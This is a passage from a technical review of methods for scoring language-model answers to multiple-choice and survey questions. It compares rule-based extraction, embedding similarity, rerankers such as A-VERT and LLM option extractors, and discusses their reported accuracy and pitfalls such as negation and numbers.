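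They also discarded responses on which annotators disagreed, which removed some of the hardest cases. According to the main text, they discarded less than 10% of responses, but that is true only of the three sets combined. The counts in the appendix are 10 of 1,078 responses on the RFQ and 126 of 600 (21%) on MMLU-Pro. All five MMLU-Pro accuracies would probably be lower on unfiltered responses.

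The classifiers learned mostly from artificial responses. The training set started from 67 handwritten templates, such as "I would go with" followed by an option, which a Llama model then paraphrased. According to the appendix, all the options in these templates came from the RFQ, so the science answers in ARC and MMLU-Pro were unlike anything in training. DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, scored 0.96 on the RFQ, the same as the rule, but only 0.60 on ARC and 0.59 on MMLU-Pro.

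Some of the "none" examples were paraphrases that the group had discarded because their embeddings were too far from the original template. A loose paraphrase can still express the right option, so training on these examples may have taught the classifier to reject correct matches.

Training results were also erratic. When Stroligo and colleagues varied the number of mismatched pairs per matching pair from one to ten, accuracy on ARC moved between 0.62 and 0.83 with no clear trend. They conclude that the ratio makes no significant difference, but such large swings make the small gaps between the four classifiers hard to interpret. Doubling the amount of "none" data raised the fourth classifier to 0.88 on ARC and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, almost level with the rule, but tripling it brought the scores back down to 0.82 and 0.64.

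An earlier comparison, in *My Answer is C*, favoured the trained classifier instead. Wang and colleagues sorted their survey responses by answer option, with refusal as a separate option. A rule that searched for an option letter followed by a full stop agreed with human labels on 55% of responses. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model agreed on 72% with four examples in its prompt, 96% or 97% after fine-tuning on 80 labelled responses, and 99% after fine-tuning on 1,000.

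Wang and colleagues used a cruder rule than the Konstanz study, a classifier more than fifty times larger, and real responses from the same models they tested. The Konstanz study shows only that a decent rule can beat a small classifier trained on templates, not that rules beat trained classifiers in general. An evaluator with a few hundred responses to label could reasonably expect a larger fine-tuned model to do better.

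Stroligo and colleagues did not test an embedding ranker or an LLM judge. They argue that a judge's output would also need cleaning, which is a fair concern but a smaller one if the judge has to reply in a fixed format. They also used the simplest workable rule and left out alternatives such as fuzzy matching, which tolerates small spelling differences.

### Responses that match no option

Researchers still use simple rules to extract answers to survey questions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) tells models to reply with only a number and extracts every number that fits the scale. Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, often listed several options instead of choosing one.

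The prompt can greatly affect how many responses go unmatched. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used a Llama model to simulate respondents to the European Social Survey. The program could read 77.28% of 863,100 responses when the prompt described the respondent in the third person, and 99.99% when it used the first person. Some of the responses it could not read contained a valid answer, but an unrelated number came first.

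Dropping unmatched responses is safe only if they would have been much like the rest. Temkit (2026) checked how much this assumption matters in *AMEL*, which studies whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts shifts a model's next one. The program could not parse 7.09% of the responses. The measured effect was 0.17 standard deviations without them, but it would be 0.03 if all the missing answers had gone one way and 0.32 if they had all gone the other. An earlier version of the program was better at recognising "no" than "yes", and correcting this raised the effect from 0.14 to 0.17.

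The same calculation works for a questionnaire. Suppose a model's readable prevention answers average 3.4 after reverse-scoring, and 10% of its answers are "none", as in the Konstanz sample. The overall average would be 3.16 if all the "none" answers scored 1, and 3.56 if they all scored 5. That range of 0.4 is wider than the gap between men and women in the human sample.

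## Cosine similarity when the model has seen the options

Word-matching rules miss a response that expresses an option's meaning in different words. Embeddings can help because developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The vectors for "Poland" and "the early Polish state" should therefore be close. For closest-option scoring, a program embeds the response and every option, then compares the response's vector with each option's.

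### From text to similarity score

Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is a typical recent embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters. Its software adds an end marker to the text, which the model then processes from left to right (*Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025). The last-layer values at the marker form the embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Because the marker comes last, the embedding can reflect the whole text, including word order.

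The usual way to compare two vectors *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Here is an invented example with two numbers per vector. The response is (0.6, 0.8), option A is (0.8, 0.6) and option B is (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing:

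- Option A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Option B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

The program picks A, so it marks the response wrong if the key is B. A score of 0.80 does not mean that the texts are 80% the same, or that B has an 80% chance of being right. Closest-option scoring needs only the ranking, while threshold scoring also needs a sensible cut-off.

Unlike token F1, cosine similarity has no term for the number of words, so a longer response doesn't automatically score lower. But each text gets only one vector, however many options it mentions. The Moon response denies one option and expresses another, and its vector may not be closer to the option it supports. Cutting a response down to its final answer before embedding it is safer.

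### Earlier attempts

Early graders used a separate vector for each word. In *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering*, Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe a system for CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. The system answers by copying a phrase from the passage, so it may copy "walked" when the question offers a choice between "walk" and "ride". To fix this, they compare the vector of each option with the vector of each word in the copied phrase, and pick the option in the most similar pair. This raised token F1 from 91.0 to 91.3. The gain could not have been much larger, because by their count only about 0.6% of CoQA's answers are choices from the question that do not appear word for word in the passage.

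In *A-OKVQA*, Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to about 25,000 questions about photographs, each with four options. They averaged the word vectors in a model's written answer, did the same for each option, and picked the option with the highest cosine similarity. The vectors came from GloVe, a widely used published set. Averaging discards word order, but that matters little here because the answers average 1.3 words. A version of GPT-3 given neither the photograph nor the options scored 35.2% this way, compared with 25.4% for random guessing, and it scored lower when the options were added to its prompt.

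*Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* (Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha, 2023) compared GloVe matching with probability scoring, which ignores the written answer. This method calculates the probability the model assigns to each option, word by word, and picks the most probable one. The fine-tuned model scored 65.7% with GloVe matching and 74.6% with probability scoring. Matching errors probably explain only part of that gap, since choosing among given options is also easier than answering without them. Probability scoring also depended on fine-tuning. Without it, the underlying model scored 56.2% with GloVe matching and 24.5%, about chance, with probability scoring.

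Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested embeddings in a different role. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared five ways of getting an answer from a model:

- letting it write freely and having people classify the text
- calculating the probability of each option's wording
- calculating the probability of each option's label
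- asking it to rate each option on a five-point scale
- comparing embeddings

The questions tested whether four models understood irony, humour, metaphor and other indirect language. Label probabilities worked best for three of the models, and free writing did slightly better for the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Embedding similarity generally did worse.

That result is weak evidence about grading, because the embedding method compared each option with the prompt, not with a response. On the Moon item, such a method might well favour "Clouds on the Moon" or "The Moon's rotation" because they mention the same subject as the question. Indirect language makes the problem worse, since an ironic remark can mean the opposite of its wording. For the Llama model, Tsvilodub and colleagues also took the vectors from the text-generating model instead of a model trained to measure similarity.

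### The Matched-and-Dashed protocol

A method from Dartmouth College does compare options with a response. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wanted to stop models from relying on option letters and on patterns in the examples that often precede a test question. Their protocol, called Matched-and-Dashed, works as follows:

1. Put an identical dash in front of every option instead of A, B, C and D.
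2. Tell the model to think step by step and finish with "the answer is" followed by the correct option, "repeated exactly as in the original".
3. Extract the final answer with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The program first looks for the last "answer is", then for "Answer:", then for any option quoted word for word. If all of these fail, it takes the last sentence.
4. Embed the extracted text and each option with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and pick the option with the highest cosine similarity.

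The comparison method is the standard one, which labels the options with letters and extracts a letter from the model's output. Both methods use the generated text, so neither has the first-token problem.

*ABCD* prompts the model to answer without changing any of the wording, although the conference's lay summary describes the model as writing the answer "in its own words". Matching the answer to an option with embeddings is therefore much easier than matching a free response.

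Matching also takes little time. For Gemma 3 12B on CommonsenseQA, it took 2.7 seconds per run, and the whole evaluation took about 3% longer than with answer letters.

### Scores on meaningless questions

Nowak and colleagues created NonsenseQA to measure how much models exploit the test format. It has 1,000 questions with four options each, all made of random words. One option per question, chosen at random, counts as correct. A model that can only guess should score about 25%.

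Each prompt began with five answered examples, which gave the models another clue to the correct option. Nowak and colleagues moved the correct option to the same position in the examples and the test questions, then repeated the test for other positions. If all five examples end with "the answer is C", a model can reply "C" every time and be right. GPT-OSS 20B explicitly referred to the examples in its reasoning, while Qwen3 8B seemed to follow the pattern without mentioning it.

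Accuracy averaged about 67% with letters and 35% with Matched-and-Dashed across 13 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. GPT-OSS fell from 95% to 54%, and the larger of two Gemma 3 models fell from 44% to 27%. With dashes and full answers, the five examples end in five different phrases, so the only remaining pattern is the position of the correct option in the list, which some models evidently still detected.

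The figures are inconsistent for the original order, where the correct options are spread evenly over the positions. According to the appendix text, every model scored around 25% with letters, but the detailed results list scores from 34% to 99%. The averages above include those results, so they are approximate, but the large drop appears in the other orders too.

### Results on real exams

Nowak and colleagues then tested the 13 models on five existing benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, ARC, MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and the French, German, Italian and Spanish parts of INCLUDE (exam questions in 44 languages).

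Their main measure is the variance of a model's accuracy across different option orders. They divide the variance under Matched-and-Dashed by the variance with letters, so a ratio below 1 means the new method is more stable. The accuracies below are averages over the 13 models and all the orders tested, and the ratios are geometric means.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with letters | Accuracy with Matched-and-Dashed | Variance ratio |
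|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.3% | 74.7% | 0.11 |
| ARC | 90.9% | 88.7% | 0.33 |
| INCLUDE | 67.6% | 64.3% | 0.23 |
| GPQA | 37.3% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.7% | 46.0% | 0.99 |
| CommonsenseQA, examples unchanged | 73.9% | 74.3% | 0.33 |

Over the five benchmarks, the mean ratio is 0.33, a threefold fall in variance. A model whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points would now have one of about 1.7. Average accuracy fell by about 3 points.

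The last row comes from a separate CommonsenseQA test in which Nowak and colleagues moved the correct option in the test questions but left the examples unchanged. In the main test, they had moved it in both, as they had for NonsenseQA. With the examples unchanged, accuracy with letters dropped by more than 5 points, while accuracy with Matched-and-Dashed hardly changed. Most of the apparent accuracy loss on CommonsenseQA therefore arose because the pattern in the examples had inflated the letter format's score. Variance also fell less, threefold instead of ninefold. An evaluator who uses ordinary examples should expect something closer to this row. On GPQA, where the examples also stayed the same, accuracy was 1 point lower and variance fell twofold.

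On MMLU-Pro, Matched-and-Dashed reduced variance for seven models and increased it for six. Many models did best on the published order both with letters and with Matched-and-Dashed. Phi-4, for example, scored 58.5% on that order with letters but averaged 43.2% over all orders, and the gap was nearly as large with Matched-and-Dashed (52.8% against 39.6%). The project page for *ABCD* suggests that the ten options per question and possible leakage of the test into training data explain these results. If a model has memorised a question in its published form, changing how it writes its answer won't remove that advantage.

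The averages also hide large differences between models. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS lost 12 points under Matched-and-Dashed, while Gemma 3 12B gained 6. Without human labels for the responses, it is impossible to tell whether such changes come from the models choosing different options or from the program misreading their choices.

### How much the embedding contributes

Matched-and-Dashed changes the labels, the form of the answer and how the program reads it. Nowak and colleagues separated the effect of the labels from that of the other two changes by testing all four combinations on NonsenseQA. When they replaced the letters with dashes but still asked for a letter, the bias fell somewhat, though Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS still scored far above chance. When they kept the letters but asked for the full text of the option, six of the 13 models scored close to 25%. With both changes, eight did. Asking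 for the full text therefore had the larger effect, and removing the letters added to it.

But "full text" in this comparison includes both writing out the option and matching it by embedding. Writing out the option probably accounts for nearly all of the difference, because it stops the model from just repeating the letter from the examples, however the answer is matched. It also prevents the model from giving the wrong letter for the answer it chose. In one ARC example, Gemma 3 12B reasoned its way to the right answer but gave the wrong letter, and it got the question right when it had to write the option out.

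Nowak and colleagues also tried other similarity functions and embedding models of different sizes and designs on CommonsenseQA. The results barely changed, and every version was more stable than the letter format. They conclude that the improvement comes from the protocol and not from a particular embedding model. That seems right, but it doesn't show that embedding models are interchangeable as graders. An exact copy of an option has a cosine similarity of 1 with that option under any embedding model, as long as the program embeds both texts in the same way, and near-copies are almost as easy to match.

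The responses were probably near-copies of the options most of the time, because most of the models reliably followed the other part of the instruction, which was to use the phrase "the answer is". On MMLU-Pro, ten of the 13 models used it in more than 95% of their outputs, and the typical rate was about 98%. Using the phrase does not prove that a model copied the option faithfully, and Nowak and colleagues do not report how often the copies were exact.

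Lower variance across option orders also does not show that the program scored the responses correctly. A grader that ignores the response and always picks the longest option would give the same score in every order, because moving the options does not change their length, but its score would measure nothing about the model. Cosine similarity is stable in the same way, since each option's score does not depend on its position.

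The most useful missing comparison is with plain string matching. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that reason about audio recordings, uses this method. Its program takes the text after the last answer tag and looks for an identical option, ignoring case. If there is none, it looks for an option contained in the text, and then for a single letter. A response that fails all three tests counts as unanswered and therefore incorrect, an outcome that Matched-and-Dashed does not have.

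String matching has a weakness that cosine similarity avoids. When several options appear in the text, the program in *Beyond Accuracy* returns the one listed first. Suppose the options are "an increase" and "an increase followed by a fall", and a model answers "It is an increase followed by a fall". The answer contains both options, so reordering them would change the score. An evaluator can fix this particular case by preferring the longest match.

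The embedding is more likely to have mattered for the two DeepSeek models. On MMLU-Pro, they used the requested phrase in only 73% and 84% of their outputs, often because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. For 17% and 10% of outputs, the program used the last sentence instead, and a whole sentence rarely matches an option exactly. One of these models also gained the most in the CommonsenseQA test with unchanged examples, rising from 44.7% with letters to 54.2%. Looser extraction and matching may explain part of that gain, because a search for a letter can fail on badly formatted text.

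*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) uses a design that could isolate the effect of the matching method. The model sees the options and replies with only the text of its answer. The program then matches that text to an option using either semantic similarity or a language model. Because both methods start from the same kind of response, differences between their scores are better evidence about the matching method than a comparison with scores from letter answers. Adding exact string matching as a third method would show how many responses need an embedding.

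## Ranking correct against wrong answers with embeddings and rerankers

Matched-and-Dashed makes matching easy by telling the model to copy an option. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no such instruction. The model can answer at any length and in any format, and a program then compares the response with texts that give the correct answer and texts that give wrong ones.

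### How A-VERT works

1. Put the key in a "correct" group and the distractors in a "wrong" group.
2. Expand both groups by inserting each option into templates, such as "Therefore, the correct answer is option B: The changing view of its lit half".
3. Score every text against the response with a ranker. This can be an embedding model with cosine similarity, or a reranker, which reads two texts together and returns one relevance score.
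4. Keep the highest score in each group.
5. Divide both scores by their sum and choose the group with the larger result.

Each multiple-choice option appears in a basic form, with its letter and text, and in four templates. The Moon question would therefore have five correct texts and 15 wrong ones, and a ten-option question would have five correct and 45 wrong.

The division in step 5 doesn't change which score is larger, provided both are positive. Steps 4 and 5 therefore amount to finding the one text that best matches the response and checking which group it came from. That makes A-VERT a form of closest-option scoring, with several wordings of each option. UnifiedQA and A-OKVQA had already compared free text with both correct and wrong answers, using simpler measures, although Aguirre and colleagues found no earlier method that did so.

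The paper's formula for the embedding version is wrong as printed. It defines the score as one minus the cosine similarity, so the score falls as two texts become more similar. Suppose the two texts in the correct group have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 with the response, and the two in the wrong group have 0.8 and 0.6. The correct group should win, because its highest similarity is 0.9 and the wrong group's is 0.8. Under the printed formula, the scores are 0.1 and 0.3 for the correct group and 0.2 and 0.4 for the wrong group. The wrong group wins by 0.4 to 0.3 because it contains the text least similar to the response.

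The paper also states that closer texts must score higher, so the method needs the cosine similarity itself. The code presumably uses it, since picking the farthest text could hardly have produced the results below.

### Why ranking needs no threshold

Threshold scoring has to decide how much similarity is enough, and the right amount varies with the length and style of the response. Here are three invented responses to the same question:

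| Response | Similarity to key | Similarity to nearest distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Long and correct | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Short and wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Any threshold low enough to accept the long correct response also accepts the wrong one. Ranking gets all three right because it compares scores only within a row.

If a ranker's scores are noisy, ranking favors the larger group, because the highest score among 45 wrong texts is more likely to be too high than the highest among five correct ones. This helps with refusals, which should count as wrong, but it can also make the program reject correct responses.

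The *A-VERT* software package offers two alternatives to the maximum. The first averages all the scores in each group. This removes the larger group's advantage, but a response that chooses one distractor closely matches only the five texts for that distractor, so the other wrong texts lower the group's average. The second averages only the highest few scores in each group. Averaging the top five would compare roughly one option's worth of text on each side, which seems a sensible compromise, although the paper tests only the maximum.

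### Results for 11 rankers

Aguirre and colleagues took 60 questions from each of 91 tasks in MMLU, MMLU-Pro and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions about short stories. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-OSS 20B) each answered all 5,460 questions, for a total of 16,380 responses. The prompts included the answer options for MMLU and MMLU-Pro but no worked examples or formatting instructions.

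The bAbI questions have no multiple-choice options, so the group took wrong answers from the code that generates the questions. For example, if a question asks who gave someone an object, the code contains every other name that could have been the answer. The program turned each name into a full sentence.

Human annotators marked each response correct or wrong according to the answer key and counted refusals as wrong. The table shows each ranker's best result from up to four configurations. The strict and lenient errors follow from the recall and balanced accuracy in the paper.

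| Ranker | Parameters (billions) | Balanced accuracy | Strict error | Lenient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 reranker | 8 | 0.956 | 0.013 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 reranker | 4 | 0.955 | 0.017 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3 reranker | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.038 | 0.078 |
| GTE reranker | 0.15 | 0.927 | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 8 | 0.847 | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.6 | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.136 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 4 | 0.836 | 0.202 | 0.126 |
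| BGE reranker | 0.6 | 0.829 | 0.231 | 0.111 |
| Jina reranker | 0.3 | 0.816 | 0.228 | 0.140 |
| Multilingual E5 embedding | 0.6 | 0.802 | 0.274 | 0.122 |
| GTE embedding | 0.15 | 0.742 | 0.371 | 0.145 |

The type of ranker mattered far more than its size. The GTE reranker beat an embedding model more than fifty times larger, and the three Qwen3 embedding models performed about as well as one another. The weaker rankers mainly made strict errors, as one would expect if noisy scores favour the larger group.

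The best embedding model did about as well as a grader that accepts every response. The published precision and recall imply that about 82% of the responses were correct, so accepting everything would match the annotators 82% of the time. The best embedding model matched them about 83% of the time. Its grader F1, which combines the precision and recall of its "correct" verdicts, was 0.888, slightly below the 0.90 for accepting everything. Grading with it would also put these models' accuracy at about 70% instead of 82%. The best reranker would put it at about 83%, because the few correct responses it rejects nearly balance the wrong ones it accepts.

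Aguirre and colleagues also compared each task's average score under A-VERT with its average under human marking. A straight line fitted to these paired scores had an R² of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is encouraging, but a line can fit perfectly even if a grader adds ten points to every score. The balanced accuracies are better evidence about individual verdicts.

### What rerankers gain by reading both texts

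An embedding model compresses the response into one vector, separately from the options. A reranker processes the response and one option together, so it can compare their individual words and give more weight to the sentence that states the answer. For the Moon response, it can connect "not" with "the Earth's shadow" while it scores option A.

A reranker takes more computation than embeddings. A program can embed each option once and reuse the vector for every response, but a reranker has to process each response again with every option. Its computation also grows faster than the input length, roughly with the square of that length in the attention layers.

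The BGE and Jina rerankers did worse than the best embedding model, so reading both texts together is not enough by itself. The Jina reranker accepts only 1,024 tokens and the E5 embedding model only 512, while the models under test could write up to 7,000. If the software cut off the end of a long response, it would often have removed the final answer. Truncation can't explain the BGE result, because BGE accepts 8,192 tokens. Its training may matter more, because developers usually train rerankers to find passages relevant to a search query, and a response that considers four options is in some sense relevant to all of them.

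The templates raised scores wherever Aguirre and colleagues used them. They make the options look more like real responses, which usually contain phrases such as "the answer is" and an explanation. The group wrote some of the templates after noticing that models tend to explain their answers, so the templates might help less with other models.

Two of the templates could cause trouble for embeddings because, besides naming the chosen option, they list every option and label each one as correct or not correct. The versions for options A and B therefore differ only in which option they name and which one they label as correct. If one of these templates scores highest in both groups, the verdict depends on the difference between two very similar texts.

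Instructions also helped the rankers that accept them. The instruction asks for the text that best represents the response's meaning, with attention to exact numbers, dates and symbols. Instructions were not essential, though, since the *A-VERT* package gives the GTE reranker none and it still reached 0.927.

### A fixed threshold on network-protocol answers

*RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested eight models on 1,482 questions about 16 network protocols, the rules that computers follow to communicate. The reference answers came from hand-built lists of each protocol's states, such as "connected", and the events that move it from one state to another. One grader used threshold scoring, accepting an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.6. The other, an LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B), decided whether the answer and the reference meant the same.

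The threshold accepted the wrong answer "Disconnected" when the reference was "Connected", and rejected the correct answer "Client sends token request to Authorization Server (AS) via token endpoint" when the reference was "Request token from AS". The wrong answer had the higher similarity, so no threshold could have graded both correctly.

Which error was more common depended on the kind of answer. When models had to name the previous state, usually in a word or two, seven of the eight models scored 6 to 11 points higher with the threshold than with the judge. The printed gap for the eighth is 26 points, but the study's averages imply about 10. When models had to describe the event that causes a change of state, which takes a phrase or sentence, all eight scored 2 to 13 points lower with the threshold.

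These differences changed the ranking of the models. On the event questions, GPT-5.2 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini both scored 0.29 with the threshold, the lowest score of the eight models. With the judge, GPT-5.2 scored 0.42, close to the best score of 0.44, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.31.

The judge is probably more accurate. Chen and colleagues checked 50 LLM judgments against their own and found 98% agreement. The sample is small and the annotators knew the study's aims, but the two examples above leave little doubt that the threshold is flawed. For the hardest questions, which asked for whole sequences of states, Chen and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8. None gave results close to those of the LLM judges, so they dropped cosine similarity for that task.

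Ranking could fix the "Disconnected" error. Each protocol has a known list of states, so an evaluator could use all the incorrect states as wrong answers. The response "Disconnected" would then match one of the wrong answers exactly and be scored as incorrect. The event questions would be harder to convert, because someone would have to choose plausible wrong events.

### Thresholds in released software

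Developers also build cosine thresholds into software, and many people use these thresholds without checking them. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined several, including one in an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. By default, the grader accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's test pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

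The main problem is that people often reverse a statement by changing one word but paraphrase it by changing most of them. In one pair, "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", and the similarity between the two full sentences was 0.96. A faithful paraphrase can easily score lower.

Frias therefore built 80 pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared equal proportions of words with the original. On the pairs with many shared words, the two best embedding models separated paraphrases from reversals with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. So the vectors contain information about the reversal, but a single threshold can't use it well because the best threshold differed between pairs with many shared words and pairs with few, typically by about 0.26.

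The test has only ten pairs of each kind. One language model wrote the sentences, which are mostly instructions and hypotheses, not exam answers. The results are still a good reason to test a default threshold before relying on it.

### Negation

NevIR is the most direct test of negation. It consists of paired passages that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each passage has a matching query, and a ranker gets credit only if it chooses the right passage for both queries. Random guessing would score 25%. A ranker that ignores the negation would choose the same passage both times and score 0%.

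van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested a wide range of models. Most of the embedding models scored below 25%, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at 22.6%, and the best, GritLM-7B, reached 39.0%. Two of the rerankers that Aguirre and colleagues used did better, with 43.5% for BGE and 65.2% for Jina. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model asked to order the two passages, reached 77.3%.

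Newer embedding models do not seem to have solved the problem. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a search system that takes 70% of its score from a Qwen3-series embedding model and the rest from two word-based measures. It ordered 10.8% of the NevIR pairs correctly. Reordering its top 20 results with the BGE reranker raised this to 43.4%, and having Qwen3-14B grade each passage from 0 to 4 raised it to 59.0%.

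Both studies tested search queries against passages, which is a different task from matching a response to an option. Jina was the best reranker on NevIR but the worst in A-VERT, so a good negation score does not guarantee good grading.

Training on examples of negation helps. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained two models on NevIR's training pairs, raising an embedding model's score from 11.1% to 50.1% and a reranker's from 34.9% to 71.3%. Both models became worse at ordinary search, although stopping the training at a better point avoided much of that loss. Only the reranker also improved on a second negation test, which suggests that the embedding model had mostly learned patterns specific to NevIR.

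### Antonyms and numbers

Embedding models learn a word's meaning partly from the words around it, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains. Opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" appear in much the same sentences, so they are hard to separate.

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, paired an English sentence with its translation into another language, then altered the English by adding a negation, replacing a word with its antonym, swapping who did what to whom, or replacing a word with a more general one. A model passed if it rated the translation as closer to the original English than to the altered version. No model passed every time, and explicit negation was consistently the easiest change to detect. Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs with one altered sentence than on single sentences. This matters for grading long responses, where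 one sentence may contain the answer.

The test compares texts across languages, including many with little training data, so its scores would probably be higher in English alone. But in a separate check of altered instructions, Frias found that a widely used embedding model was worst at detecting changed quantities and the weakening of "must" to "should", and better at detecting negation.

Numbers are a particular concern for exams. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number (a 20% stake or a 5% stake). The models chose the right answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best embedding model in the A-VERT test, scored 69.9% on percentages but only 52.3% on four-digit whole numbers.

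This test probably overstates the problem for grading, because it requires a model to work out that 20 is more than 15, while a grader usually only has to notice which option matches the number in the response. Even so, when the options are numerical, comparing the numbers directly with a program is safer than relying on an embedding.

Ranking avoids these errors when a response repeats an option exactly. For a paraphrase such as "the rate goes up", the result still depends on whether the ranker scores "increases the rate" higher than "decreases the rate".

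### Limits of the A-VERT results

A-VERT needs at least one wrong answer for every question. Multiple-choice tests include wrong answers, and bAbI's code could generate them, but many open questions have no such source. An evaluator would have to write the wrong answers or generate them with a language model, and the result would depend on how well they covered the mistakes that models make.

Exam distractors create a different difficulty because their writers choose them to resemble the correct answer. Aguirre and colleagues think this resemblance may explain why the scores of correct and wrong answers were closer together on MMLU and MMLU-Pro than on bAbI. They also found that the gap between these scores tended to be smaller when the ranker was wrong. An evaluator could therefore send responses with small gaps to a person, but would again have to set a threshold.

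The balanced accuracies combine all three tests, and MMLU's 57 subjects make up nearly two thirds of the questions, so these figures mostly describe responses from models that were given the options. Aguirre and colleagues do not give a separate figure for bAbI, where the models answered without seeing options. They compared A-VERT with exact matching and first-token probabilities, but those methods used different prompts with worked examples, so some of the differences come from the prompts.

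The A-VERT paper also presents its method as an alternative to LLM judges that needs less compute, but it doesn't run a judge on the same responses. A-VERT clearly uses less compute than a judge with hundreds of billions of parameters, but its advantage over a small judge is less clear. For a ten-option question, the reranker processes the response 50 times, once with each text. A judge with 8 billion parameters could read the response and all the options once, then write a short verdict.

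## Language models that read the chosen option out of an answer

An option extractor is a language model that reads a response together with all the options and returns the letter of the option chosen in the response, or "none". A program then checks the letter against the key, which the extractor does not need.

For the Moon response, a capable extractor should return B. A letter is more informative than a verdict of correct or incorrect because it shows which distractor a wrong response matches. Extracting a letter also works for questionnaires.

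### What the prompt has to contain

The extractor needs the full text of every option, since a response may repeat an option's wording without its letter. It also needs a way to report that the response contains no choice. One prompt in use in late 2026 instructs the extractor to return the option most similar to the answer, or the letter Z if no option is similar. Z is convenient because tests almost never have 26 options.

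Asking for the "most similar" option is a little risky, because the Moon response shares the most words with the option it rejects. It is safer to ask for the response's final answer. The prompt should also tell the extractor not to solve the question, for example:

> Report which of the options below the response gives as its final answer. Do not solve the question yourself or correct the response, even if it is wrong. Return one letter. If the response refuses, chooses no option or chooses several, return Z.

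Prompts written for older language models can fail with newer ones. In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested models on 20 sets of questions about images and used GPT-OSS 120B wherever the grading needed a language model. It replied "You didn't ask a question" to some of the default prompts, which were unfinished texts for older models to complete, so Smith and Ferrie reworded them. A program that accepts any standalone letter, ignoring case, could read the "a" in that reply as option A.

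### Extractors that answer the question themselves

Language models did poorly at this task in early tests. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked 26 small open models whether various facts, misconceptions and conspiracy theories were true. The options were "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer". A script extracted the chosen letter by removing stock phrases and looking for wording such as "the answer is". Khatun and Brown checked 1,809 responses by hand and found that the script had extracted the correct letter for about 95% of them, while ChatGPT had done so for about 66.4%.

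The script found a letter in 1,081 of these responses, and ChatGPT was right on 65% of those. The script found no answer in the other 728, often because the model had listed every option or continued the prompt. All but seven of the 728 did lack an answer. ChatGPT was wrong on 234 of them, so it must have reported an answer that was not there at least 227 times.

The prompt may have contributed to these errors, since it required a single letter from A to D and allowed "None" only further down. An earlier version presented the response as part of ChatGPT's own chat history, and ChatGPT sometimes answered the original question instead of extracting an answer. Quoting the conversation worked better, but some of the extracted letters still differed from the tested model's answer.

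Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, reported the same fault in small extractors. They were testing a way to make small models reason at greater length and lacked the computing power for a large extractor. The small extractors often worked out the correct answer from their own knowledge instead of reporting the one in the response. The paper gives no figures for this. If the method changed a model's reasoning without correcting its final answer, the extractor could supply the correct answer and make the method look successful.

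Suppose an extractor replaces the response's answer with its own 20% of the time, whether or not the response was right, and its own answers are right 80% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 48%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 88%, so the gap between them would shrink from 50 points to 40.

Hiding the question from the extractor makes this less likely but isn't a complete fix. Chandak and colleagues showed that a small model can find some correct options from the options alone, and some responses are hard to interpret without the question. An evaluator can test for the fault by giving the extractor responses that clearly choose a wrong option on easy questions, and some that choose nothing. If the extractor often returns the correct option for these, it is answering the questions itself instead of reading the responses.

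Belitsky and colleagues used rules instead. They added "So the correct choice is" to the end of each response and let the model write up to ten more tokens. A program searched the result for a letter and then for the exact text of one option. If neither search identified the chosen option, the program made the model choose a valid letter.

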